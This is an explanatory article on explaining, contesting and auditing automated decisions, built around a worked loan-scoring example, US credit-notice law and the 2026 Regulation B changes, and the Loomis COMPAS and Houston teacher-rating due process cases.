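# Explaining, contesting and auditing automated decisions

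## What it means to explain, contest and audit an automated decision

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or that a human makes while relying heavily on the software's output. Banks use automated decisions to grant or refuse credit, employers to screen job applications, and welfare offices to choose which claims to investigate. Some of the software applies rules written by people, but much of it applies a model, which is a formula or program whose settings a computer has worked out from records of past cases. The person the decision is about is called the decision subject, and each piece of information the model uses about her, such as her income, is called a feature. Since the 1970s, lawmakers, courts and researchers have argued over what the decision subject may learn about such a decision and how anyone can check whether it was right.

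A woman applies to a bank for a loan. Software scores her application, and the bank turns her down. If she asks why, she is asking for an explanation, an account of why a system gave a particular output or of how it works in general. If she thinks the refusal was wrong, she needs contestability, the practical ability to challenge a past decision and get someone to review and reverse it. If she wants to know whether the system works properly for applicants in general, she needs an audit, a systematic check of a system's behaviour or records against a standard. The system's owner, a hired auditor, a regulator or an outsider may carry out the audit.

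A good answer to one question about a decision can leave others open. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) imagines an applicant whose lender cites insufficient credit history and a high debt-to-income ratio. This explanation would satisfy many disclosure rules, but she still cannot check whether the lender had her figures right, test whether different figures would have changed the result, or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants.

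### Explanation and justification

An explanation also differs from a justification, which gives reasons why a decision is acceptable. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Arguing with AI*, illustrates the difference with a bank loan. The explanation of a refusal might be that the applicant's debt-to-income ratio is above a threshold. The justification might be that lending above the threshold would break the bank's responsible-lending policy and leave the applicant with debt she cannot afford. The applicant can contest the facts, by showing that the bank has her ratio wrong, or the norm, by arguing that some principle of fair lending should override the policy. Both challenges depend on records because, as *Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out, nobody can contest an input or a rule that the organisation never recorded.

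*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) uses the word "justification" for the case for using a model at all on a whole population. That case covers whether the model is reliable, works equally well for different groups, and respects the rules of the institution that uses it. Developers and institutions carry the burden of proof, and experts produce the evidence. When someone contests a single decision, the burden shifts to the decision subject, usually a layperson, who has to find the error in her own case.

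The two usages fit together, since a policy that justifies one refusal has to justify every refusal like it. But a bank can have excellent reasons for using its model and still have refused this woman by mistake. If the model is right about 95 per cent of applicants, she may belong to the other 5 per cent. Most audits have the same limit because, as Stewart notes, they work at the level of populations. An audit can uncover a pattern that no single applicant could see, such as a higher refusal rate for one group, but it seldom settles whether a given refusal was correct.

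### Contestability and recourse

Much of the technical research on helping people who receive unfavorable decisions concerns recourse, the ability to get a better decision next time by changing one's own circumstances. A bank offers recourse when it tells an applicant that it would lend to her if she paid off part of her debt. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, cite an observation by the philosopher Mark Alfano and the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian that such advice presupposes that the original decision was correct. If the bank used faulty data, the applicant should appeal the decision rather than change her circumstances. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, start from the same contrast between recourse and contesting a decision, and build a formal theory of when a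 decision is open to challenge.

Someone seeking recourse and the bank advising her can both gain from good advice, but in a dispute they want different things. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call these cooperative and adversarial settings in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, and a refused loan is their standing example of an adversarial one. A bank that expects the applicant to use its explanation against it has little incentive to give her real insight into the system. This argument from incentives doesn't show how often banks mislead anyone, but it gives a reason to doubt that a method that helps engineers find faults in their own model will work as well for a customer looking for a fault the bank would prefer to leave alone.

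People disagree about how much the word "contestability" should cover. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions to the Australian government on its proposed AI ethics framework and found agreement that contestability protects individuals, but little agreement about what it is. Huang and Grote limit it to information that a decision subject can use as a basis for demanding that the decision-maker revoke the decision. This information must be good enough to trigger a review, but not necessarily to overturn the result. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition that includes the power to influence how the system decides in future.

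The widest accounts begin before any decision exists. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, reviewed research published between 2016 and 2021 and drew from it five features of a contestable system:

- built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour, for instance a second, independent system that flags disagreements
- interactive control, so that people can correct or override a decision
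- explanations of the system's behaviour
- human review, on request
- tools with which decision subjects or outsiders can scrutinise the system as a whole

Explanation is one of five features on a list presented as preliminary. According to the same source, a human reviewer at the end of the process is a poor safeguard if she has no authority to change the outcome or sees only what the software shows her. Because the list is a synthesis of proposals, it offers no evidence that a system with all five features corrects more mistakes.

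Stewart lists the ways a challenge can fail. The decision subject may get no reason, or one she cannot check. She may have evidence but nowhere to take it. The appeal body may have no standards for deciding, or she may win and nobody corrects the record. Stewart also coded 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among the cases that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had obtained some evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 where they had obtained none. Stewart says this gap is almost certainly due to selection and claims no causal effect. A single researcher did the coding, and in borderline cases counted a challenger as having partial access if she could make specific, testable claims about the system, so the measure of access partly reflects how strong her case already was.

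### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

An explanation can come from the model itself or from a separate method. An interpretable model, such as a short points table or a brief list of if-then rules, is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation from input to output. When people cannot read the model directly, a separate method can produce a post-hoc explanation after the model has given its output. One common form is feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its share in the output. Another is the counterfactual explanation, which states a small change in the inputs that would have changed the decision, for example "the bank would have approved the loan if your income had been 5,000 higher."

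Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) makes the best-known case against relying on post-hoc methods when the stakes are high. The argument starts from faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the system computed. If a second, simpler model matched the first perfectly, the bank could use the simpler model instead. If the match is imperfect, some of the explanations are wrong, and a person reading one cannot tell whether hers is among them. This argument applies to explanations that stand in for the whole model. A counterfactual is a much narrower claim, and the bank can check it by running the model again on the changed input.

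Rudin also disputes the usual defence of complicated models, that they predict better. She reports that simple models often do about as well when the data are a table of meaningful features, as in lending. In a project she worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. But a simple model helps decision subjects only if they can see it, and Rudin counts even a short formula as a black box if it is secret.

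Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as "Late payments counted heavily against you." A global explanation covers the whole model, such as "The model subtracts 30 points for each late payment." Post-hoc methods are mostly local because, as Bordt and colleagues observe, there is no general way to summarise everything a complicated model does.

### Who wants an explanation

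People want explanations for different purposes. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) sorts the people around a machine-learning system by role, with a loan as one example. The developers want to improve the model. The counter staff who operate it want to enter the right data and answer questions. Senior staff set the policy that turns a score into an offer, and want to be sure that it leads to good decisions. The applicant wants to challenge the result or do better next time. A regulator, or an ombudsman who handles customers' complaints, examines whether the lender followed the rules. Some of these aims conflict. For example, a lender may fear that an applicant who understands the score too well will game it.

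A court also needs to know what the decision-maker did in the case before it and by what authority, so an account of the model alone is not enough. According to *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), a study of public defenders, the information a challenger needs depends on who is contesting, what they contest (one output, a human decision based on it, or the entire system) and at what stage.

Organisations have mostly used explanations for their own purposes. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations and found that explanations of single predictions went mainly to the engineers who built the models, who used them to look for faults. Explanations rarely reached the people affected by the decisions. In finance, where every model in use has to go through an internal audit, data scientists who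 did not yet use explanation methods hoped these would help them check whether a model was sound. The interviews are several years old and the sample leaned towards members of one industry partnership, but a later experiment suggests that developers struggle to explain results to users even when they are required to. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025), developers had to write explanations for end users of a system that analysed images. Most supplied technical material such as evaluation statistics. For individual results, 98 per cent of the solutions marked regions of the image, often with no guidance on how to read the marks. A developer can use such marks to check a model, but the person who receives the result learns little from them about whether it was wrong.

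### A worked example

Suppose that the bank in the opening example scores applicants with this formula, and lends to anyone who reaches 540:

Score = 500 + 4 × income in thousands − 5 × debt in thousands + 10 × years at address − 30 × late payments

The applicant has an income of 30 thousand and a debt of 12 thousand, and has lived at her address for one year. The bank's file shows two late payments, one of which belongs to someone else.

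| Feature | In the bank's file | Points | In truth | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | | 500 | | 500 |
| Income (thousands) | 30 | +120 | 30 | +120 |
| Debt (thousands) | 12 | −60 | 12 | −60 |
| Years at address | 1 | +10 | 1 | +10 |
| Late payments | 2 | −60 | 1 | −30 |
| Total | | **510** | | **540** |

The bank refuses her a loan with a score of 510, though she should have received it. Such mistakes can occur even in simple systems. Freiesleben and colleagues mention public records that concern a different person with the same name. The software calculated the score correctly, and the formula may be sound.

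A letter that gives "late payments" as the main reason will not help her, because she did once pay late and the reason looks true. The letter would have to specify two late payments.

If the bank published its formula, she could enter her own figures, get a score of 540 and know that something had gone wrong. If it also told her that she scored 510, she would know that her score was 30 points too low. She still would not know why, because an extra late payment, a debt recorded as 18 thousand or an income recorded as 22.5 thousand would each explain the difference.

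A feature attribution might show that late payments took 60 points off her score. She could mistake this for a harsh penalty for one late payment. To work out that the bank had counted two, she would need to know either how many late payments it recorded or how many points it deducts for each one.

Several counterfactual explanations are true in her case. She would have reached 540 with 7.5 thousand more income, with 6 thousand less debt, with three more years at her address, or with one fewer late payment. Only the last exposes the mistake, because it implies two late payments and she knows she has one. A tool for recourse would probably leave it out, because nobody can undo a past late payment. It might advise her to pay off 6 thousand of debt instead. If she did, her next application would succeed, but she would have paid to make up for the bank's error, and the false entry would stay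 in her file.

A global account of the model would contain nothing about her file, and an audit of the model's accuracy would probably find no problem. An audit that compared a sample of files with their sources might catch the error in her file if the sample included it. Either way, it would show how common such errors are. They could be very common in systems that use many inputs. Rudin calculates that if staff mistype 1 per cent of entries on a form with more than 130 of them, over half of all forms will contain an error. With exactly 130 entries and independent errors, the share is about 73 per cent.

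A copy of the four recorded values would help her most, though it would not explain how the model works. Huang and Grote reach this conclusion from a similar case, in which a mortgage was refused because of wrong data. They claim that asking applicants to confirm their records guarantees that any error will be found, which is too strong because people overlook mistakes even in data they supplied themselves. The idea is also old, and *Shaping Our Tools* (2020) describes several American privacy laws that already entitle people to see and correct the information an organisation uses about them. Freiesleben and colleagues would also let the applicant run the model on other inputs, so that she could see for herself that one fewer late payment turns the refusal into an approval.

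The record gives her enough to demand a review. To get the refusal overturned, she must also show that the second late payment is not hers and reach someone at the bank with the authority to correct the file and score her again.

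## Credit refusals in the United States and the duty to give reasons

If the applicant in the example lived in the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would require the bank, as a lender, to give her its reasons for refusing credit, in a letter known as an adverse action notice. A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, would let her see and dispute the file that a credit bureau keeps on her.

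### Why Congress asked for reasons

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Two years later it re-enacted the law with a longer list of forbidden grounds, including race, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator now responsible for the Act, recounts this history in its rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

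The Senate report on the 1976 amendments gave two purposes for requiring specific reasons. Lenders who know they must explain a refusal would be less likely to discriminate, and rejected applicants would learn "where and how their credit status is deficient", for example that they had recently moved to the area, had just changed jobs or already owed too much. Consumer Compliance Outlook, a Federal Reserve publication for banks' compliance staff, quotes the passage in *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*.

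The second purpose is close to recourse because it treats the applicant as the one who needs to improve. The quoted passage is about discouraging prejudice and teaching people how credit works, but an applicant can also use a notice to catch a lender's mistake, which the CFPB later listed among the benefits of notices.

### What a lender must disclose

Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve Board wrote and the CFPB took over in 2011, sets out the detailed requirements. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The duty also covers existing accounts, for instance when a bank closes a customer's credit line or lowers its limit.

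Regulation B requires lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. A lender can't just cite its internal standards or say that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score. A letter telling the woman in the example only that she scored 510 and needed 540 would break the rule.

*Comment for 1002.9*, the CFPB's official commentary on the regulation, requires a lender to give as reasons only factors that it actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even when its connection with repaying a loan is unclear, as with "age of automobile". But the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence", for example, without adding that the residence was too short.

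The bank doesn't have to tell the applicant how many late payments it recorded, how many points each one took off her score or what value would have been good enough, so she lacks most of what she would need to find the error in her file. European courts have since required more of credit scorers under the GDPR, including an explanation of how they used a person's data.

Many lenders combine a score with a decision by an employee, and the commentary covers these cases too. If the application fails at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the score. If it passes and an employee then refuses it, the reasons must come from what the employee reviewed, even if the score used the same information. If the score is borderline and an employee then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both stages. A lender that had enough information to decide also can't give "incomplete application"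 as its reason.

### How reason codes come out of a score

A reason code is a number that stands for a standard phrase, such as "length of residence". The scoring software identifies which features lowered the applicant's score the most and attaches their codes to the score, and the lender prints the matching phrases in the letter. FICO (2013), the company behind a widely used American credit score, published lists of its codes and phrases for lenders to consult when they refuse someone. It advised lenders to check with FICO and their own lawyers before changing the wording.

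To say that a feature cost someone points, the lender needs a baseline, because points lost are always lost compared with something. Take the bank's formula from the worked example, and suppose that the average applicant has an income of 40 thousand, a debt of 8 thousand, six years at the same address and one late payment. The bank can then find the reasons in three steps:

1. Subtract the applicant's value for each feature from the average, or the average from her value where a higher number is worse.
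2. Multiply the difference by the points that the formula attaches to the feature. Her income is 10 thousand below average, at 4 points per thousand, so it costs her 40 points.
3. Rank the features by points lost and report those at the top.

She has lived at her address for five years less than the average applicant, which lowers her score by 50 points and makes length of residence the top reason. Income lowers it by 40 points, late payments by 30 and debt by 20. Together these make up the 140-point difference between the average applicant's score of 650 and her 510.

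The bank could instead compare her with the best values in its records, say an income of 60 thousand, no debt, ten years at the address and no late payments. Her income then loses her 120 points and becomes the top reason, ahead of length of residence, which loses her 90.

The commentary describes two acceptable methods. One compares the applicant with the average for all applicants, as in the first calculation. The other compares her with the average for people whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. Suppose that people who just passed had on average an income of 35 thousand, a debt of 13 thousand, two and a half years at their address and two late payments. Those values give a score of 540.

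| Feature (her value in the file) | Points lost against all applicants | Points lost against those who just passed | Points lost against the best values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (30 thousand) | 40 | **20** | **120** |
| Debt (12 thousand) | 20 | −5 | 60 |
| Years at address (1) | **50** | 15 | 90 |
| Late payments (2) | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| Total | 140 | 30 | 330 |

All three columns are arithmetically correct, but they differ because each measures something slightly different. Even the commentary's two methods produce different top reasons for her refusal. The top reason is length of residence, which she can remedy only by waiting, when she is compared with all applicants, but income when she is compared with those who just passed.

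The false late payment lowered her score by exactly the 30 points she needed, yet no column ranks late payments first. The middle column omits them because people who just passed also had two on average. A bank using that method could comply with the rule on selecting reasons and still send her a letter that doesn't mention the item the bank got wrong.

The commentary does not list comparison with the best values among its methods. A lender may use another method if its results are "substantially similar" to those of either accepted method, but the commentary sets no test for similarity. In this case, comparison with the best values gives the same two leading features as comparison with the average for all applicants, but in reverse order. A bank that listed both features would have a reasonable defence. If it listed only one, its choice of baseline would determine whether the applicant read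 "income" or "length of residence". Regulation B does not fix the number of reasons, though the CFPB advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

These calculations are easy because the formula adds up separate points for each feature. A lender has no such table of points for a model in which the effect of income depends on debt, age of account and many other features. Many lenders use tools such as LIME and SHAP, which explain a prediction by weighting its inputs. The research group FinRegLab has tested these tools on lending models.

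### The right to see and dispute the file

The Fair Credit Reporting Act comes closer to what the applicant needs. According to the Federal Reserve's procedures for bank examiners, a lender that refuses someone wholly or partly because of a credit bureau's report must disclose the numerical score it used and the range of possible scores. Similar procedures, which RegAlert reposted, require the lender to name the bureau and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of her report. The lender must also state that the bureau did not make the decision and can't explain it.

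The applicant may therefore receive two sets of reasons. One set, required by the Fair Credit Reporting Act, lists up to four key factors that lowered her credit score, in order of importance, or five if the number of recent credit enquiries is one of them. The other, required by the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives the reasons for the lender's decision, which may also have depended on her income or her job. The CFPB does not let lenders substitute one set for the other.

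In the report, she could see two late payments, recognise that one was not hers and dispute it. The bureau would then have to investigate, usually within 30 days, and remove the entry if it was wrong or if nobody could verify it. Credit bureaus, unlike the bank, must show her the recorded entries, so she can find an error that a list of reasons would not reveal.

It works only if the mistake came from outside the bank. The duties to disclose the source apply to information from credit bureaus. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* (2013) also lists certain other third parties and companies affiliated with the lender. If the bank's own staff had entered another customer's late payment in her record, her credit report might show nothing wrong. Even a successful dispute corrects the file without reversing the refusal. Neither Act obliges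 the lender to reconsider an old application, so she would have to request reconsideration or apply again.

Errors in credit files are common enough to matter. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, reported to Congress on 1,001 people who had reviewed their credit reports with a researcher's help. About 26 per cent found at least one error that might have affected their score. Of all participants, roughly one in five got a credit bureau to change a report after a dispute, and 13 per cent saw their score change. About 5 per cent moved into a better risk category, which could have meant a cheaper loan.

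Those are good odds for people who dispute errors, but the study's participants had help finding them. The study also counted an error as confirmed when the bureau changed the report, which is an imperfect test. A bureau may delete a correct entry because the company that supplied it never replied, or keep a false one because the company repeated it. In a 2015 follow-up, the Commission spoke to 121 people whose disputed information had stayed in their reports. Of these, 84 still believed at least some of it was wrong.

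It is harder to establish whether the notices help anyone. The CFPB has called them "a key educational tool", but the sources it cited, a 1983 appeals court ruling and the Senate report of 1976, only show what lawmakers hoped the notices would do. A study would need to compare what applicants understood, disputed or changed after receiving different kinds of notice, or none. The dispute figures don't answer this question, because the Commission's participants had a researcher to prompt them and did not depend on a refusal letter.

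In October 2020 the CFPB held an online event where teams from the financial industry designed better electronic notices. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook, some teams proposed telling applicants how to improve their chances next time, while others suggested chatbots, personalised videos or links to more help. Most of these ideas serve the educational purpose but would do little to reveal a false entry in an applicant's file.

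### Complex algorithms and the withdrawn circulars

Regulation B was written for points-based scoring and decisions by loan officers, and lenders using machine learning were unsure how to apply it. In an early blog post, summarised in Consumer Compliance Outlook, the CFPB said the rules were flexible enough for AI because lenders did not have to explain how a factor related to creditworthiness and could add their own reasons to the sample forms.

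Two later documents put more weight on the lender's obligations. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB concluded that lenders are not exempt from giving specific reasons for a refusal, even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately.

In September 2023 the CFPB explained in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), published in the Federal Register the following April, that a lender could not just choose the closest reason from the checklist in the CFPB's sample forms. If an algorithm refused someone credit because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender believed that the profession mattered because of future earnings. If a bank cut a customer's credit limit because of where he shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.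 The bank would likely have to name the type of shop, its location or the goods he bought.

Specific reasons matter more when lenders use unusual data. An applicant expects a lender to look at her debts but may not know that it also looks at where she shops. If the letter describes this only as "purchasing history", she can't correct the record or object to the practice. The CFPB (2023) warned in its press release against treating notices as a box-ticking exercise.

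On 12 May 2025 the CFPB, under new leadership, withdrew both circulars. Its notice, the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), covered 67 documents and gave three reasons for withdrawing them all:

- The bureau would now issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance.
- It was cutting its enforcement to what the law strictly required, and so had less need of guidance.
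- Companies had little ground for relying on documents that were not binding.

None of these is an argument that the circulars misread the Act. The bureau added that it might reissue some guidance after a review, but in the meantime would not prioritize pursuing companies that departed from the guidance.

The legal duty hardly changed. The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, points out that the statute, the regulation and the official commentary all remained in force (NCLC, 2025). It advises lawyers to keep using the circulars' reasoning, since a court can find an argument persuasive even if the agency no longer stands by it. That advice is sound for the main points. For instance, the ban on ticking the closest box comes from Regulation B's own explanation of its sample forms, which the 2023 circular quoted. The examples about professions and shopping are easier to challenge,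 because the CFPB was applying the general rule to new facts, and a court may apply it differently.

Weaker enforcement is the greater loss. A right to specific reasons does little for applicants if nobody checks whether the reasons are true, and applicants can't tell from the letter. Other federal agencies and the states can still act, but the federal agency mainly responsible for the Act had announced that it would do less.

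The same notice withdrew guidance on credit files, including a 2022 circular on how thoroughly bureaus must investigate disputes and a 2021 opinion on matching records to people by name alone. Matching by name alone can produce the error in the example. The notice also left the Fair Credit Reporting Act unchanged.

### The 2026 rule on disparate impact

In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B. The new rule left the section on notices unchanged but removed the effects test, which concerned disparate impact, where a policy looks neutral but puts one group at a disadvantage. Under the old commentary, which the NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) reprints, such a policy could be illegal even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The lender could defend the policy by showing that it met a legitimate business need that a less harmful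 policy could not reasonably meet as well.

The bank gives applicants 10 points for each year at the same address. If people of one ethnic group moved house more often, the bank would refuse more of them, even if nobody there had thought about ethnicity. A refusal letter that gave "length of residence" as the reason would be accurate but would not reveal this pattern. An audit could reveal it, and the effects test gave such a finding legal force. Under the new rule, the bank would break the Act only if it had designed or used the points as a stand-in for ethnicity, intending to favour or disadvantage a group.

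The CFPB's case rests mainly on the wording of the statute. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that an anti-discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the mindset of those who take them, and when that reading fits the law's purpose. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids a lender to "discriminate" against an applicant "on the basis of" race, sex or other protected traits, and the CFPB argues that this wording doesn't refer to consequences. It also argues that lenders who fear being sued over unequal results may consider race or sex when designing their policies, which the Act was meant to prevent, or may avoid new methods whose effects they can't predict.

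Opponents answer that Congress made its intention clear. In a 1976 report, a Senate committee told courts and agencies they could consider the effects of a lender's practices, and cited *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 ruling that established disparate impact in employment law, as a guide. Regulators of both parties followed this reading for nearly fifty years, and NCLC stresses that Congress amended the Act several times without objecting.

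NCLC also argues that the text supports disparate impact, because the words "on the basis of" resemble those in *Griggs*. This argument is weaker, because the employment provision in *Griggs* also covers practices that "adversely affect" a worker's status, and the credit Act has no such phrase. The legislative history is much harder for the CFPB to dismiss. The bureau accepts that the congressional reports are evidence for disparate impact but replies that they cannot outweigh the text. The dispute therefore depends largely on how much weight a judge gives to legislative history relative to the text of a law.

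The policy dispute is about what lenders would do without the effects test. One industry group told the CFPB that lenders already have every incentive to find creditworthy customers, whatever their background. America's Credit Unions' *Final Regulation B rule will provide clarity and protect consumers* (2026) welcomed the rule as a way to reduce uncertainty and avoid discouraging "innovative, inclusive credit programs". Critics replied that lenders' growing use of AI made the test more important, because complex models can produce unintended unequal results. Some commenters asked the CFPB whether lenders could still lawfully run statistical checks on their own decisions, for example by estimating applicants' ethnicity from other data. Without such checks, a lender may not know that its model has an unequal effect.

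The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them against the rule, and adopted it as proposed. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, and barred for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who may join special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. It took effect on 21 July 2026.

Lenders in the United States may still face disparate-impact claims under state laws and under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, as the law firm Cooley notes in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). For a car loan or a credit card, whether an applicant can bring such a claim now depends largely on the state where they live.

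Courts also make the final decision about what the Equal Credit Opportunity Act means. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute. For this reason, one industry commenter wanted the CFPB to delete the effects test without stating that the Act excludes it, and to leave that question to the courts.

Two lawsuits may let judges answer that question. The National Fair Housing Alliance, which had urged the CFPB in December 2025 to leave the regulation as it was, sued in Washington in May 2026. It argues that the rule conflicts with the Act and that the CFPB failed to respond properly to comments or to weigh the costs and benefits. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development groups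 brought a second case in Massachusetts on 29 October, while the first was still undecided.

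## Two secret scores in American courts, COMPAS and Houston's teacher ratings

When a government body uses a score against someone, the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution gives that person a protection that a bank's customer lacks. A state may not take away anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law, which normally includes a fair chance to answer the evidence. In 2016 and 2017, two courts considered what due process requires when a private company calculates the score and keeps its method secret. One case concerned a prison sentence in Wisconsin, and the other concerned teachers' jobs in Houston, Texas.

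### Loomis and the COMPAS score

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car during a shooting, which he denied. Before sentencing, the judge received a report on his background with scores from COMPAS, a program the company Northpointe designed to help corrections staff plan supervision and treatment. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate his risk of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three of its risk scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores, and imposed sentences that included six years in prison.

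Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. Defendants in Wisconsin have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, so earlier rulings had let them read and correct the background report. But Northpointe treats the weights in COMPAS as a trade secret, so Loomis could not find out how the program had turned his answers into scores. He also objected that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, and that COMPAS takes sex into account.

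In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. On secrecy, the court reasoned that Loomis had seen the same COMPAS report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions with their answers, including that police had arrested him 12 times. He could correct a wrong answer, or use other evidence to argue that the scores were too high.

This reasoning deals with wrong inputs, such as the extra late payment in the loan example. It gives a defendant no way to find a fault in the weights or the software, and a defendant who spots a wrong answer still can't tell how much it changed his score. Secrecy also meant that neither side could prove how COMPAS used sex. Loomis believed that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state believed that it only compared men with other men. The court held that taking sex into account made the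 scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex in sentencing him.

The court did restrict how judges may use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Nor may a score be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any background report that includes COMPAS scores must list these limits and warn the judge that:

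- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet checked it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating.
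- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

Judges learn from the warnings to be careful with a score, but not how far to discount it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a separate opinion that the justices themselves had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. She also wrote that the court had made a mistake in refusing Northpointe's request to file a brief.

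The court upheld Loomis's sentence because it found that the trial judge had given the scores "little or no weight". The judge had said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been the same without them. That statement is hard to reconcile with the original hearing, where the judge named the risk tools among the reasons for ruling out probation. Loomis then petitioned the US Supreme Court, which asked for the views of the solicitor general, the federal government's lawyer before the court, and then declined the case, according to the law blog Written Description (2017).

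### The Houston teachers

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers partly by their students' progress in standardised tests. The software company SAS calculated the ratings with a system called EVAAS. In outline, it worked like this:

1. SAS compared the average growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course.
2. It divided the result by its standard error, a measure of how much the result could vary by chance.
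3. The result placed the teacher in one of five bands. Anything from −1 up to 1 meant no detectable difference from average, and anything below −2 meant "well below" it.

A teacher at −2.01 therefore received a worse rating than one at −1.99, though the teachers' expert witness said there was no meaningful difference between them.

In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract, and set a goal of keeping no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. Education Week (2017) reports that the teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers.

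In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge in the Southern District of Texas started from an established rule that a public school must tell a teacher why it is dismissing her in enough detail for her to show any error. He defined an accurate score narrowly, as one that SAS had calculated correctly by its own method, from the right data and with working software. He treated whether the method measured good teaching as a separate question.

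Even by this narrow definition, nobody outside SAS could check a score. SAS kept its code secret from both the district and the teachers, and the district did not verify the scores or hire anyone else to. The district admitted that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher would get.

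The district also admitted that it would not promptly correct a score it knew to be wrong. To correct it, SAS would have to repeat the analysis for the whole district, at the district's expense, and every other teacher's score might change. A teacher would therefore need the data behind every other teacher's score to verify her own.

The judge relied on a 1982 appeals court ruling about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The controllers could question the laboratory's director, but their urine samples no longer existed, so they could not have them retested. The appeals court held that due process entitled them to test the evidence themselves. The Houston judge thought the teachers' case was stronger in one respect, because drug tests are routine and widely accepted, while experts disagreed about how to measure a teacher's effectiveness.

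SAS did not have to publish anything. The judge wrote that if a public agency makes such decisions with algorithms too secret for due process, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

The teachers' other claims failed. They argued that the scores had no rational connection with good teaching. The judge disagreed, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools" and one of the teachers' own experts had accepted that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results. The judge also rejected claims that the system was too vague and that it treated teachers unequally.

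The judge had only refused to decide the due process claim in the district's favour without a trial, so the teachers had not won the case either. The two sides settled in October 2017. According to the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the district agreed to restrict its use of such scores, set up a panel with teachers on it to discuss appraisals, and pay $237,000 in legal costs. A statement quoted by Ravitch (2017), in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston*, explains that in practice the agreement ended dismissals based on the scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. The district had already dropped its contract with SAS in 2016, but had told the court it was still considering similar systems.

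### Why the outcomes differed

The teachers got further than Loomis, although he stood to lose his liberty and they only their jobs. The main reason is that the decisions about the teachers depended more on the score. The Wisconsin court accepted that Loomis would have received the same sentence without COMPAS, and his lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned the score. Houston's district also argued that the score was only one factor, but the judge did not believe it, since the district's own policy used the score to define which teachers were ineffective.

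The inputs differed too. Loomis could check a list of facts about his own life, while a teacher's score depended on the results of students she had never met. The teachers also had less to prove at that stage, since they only needed enough evidence to justify a trial.

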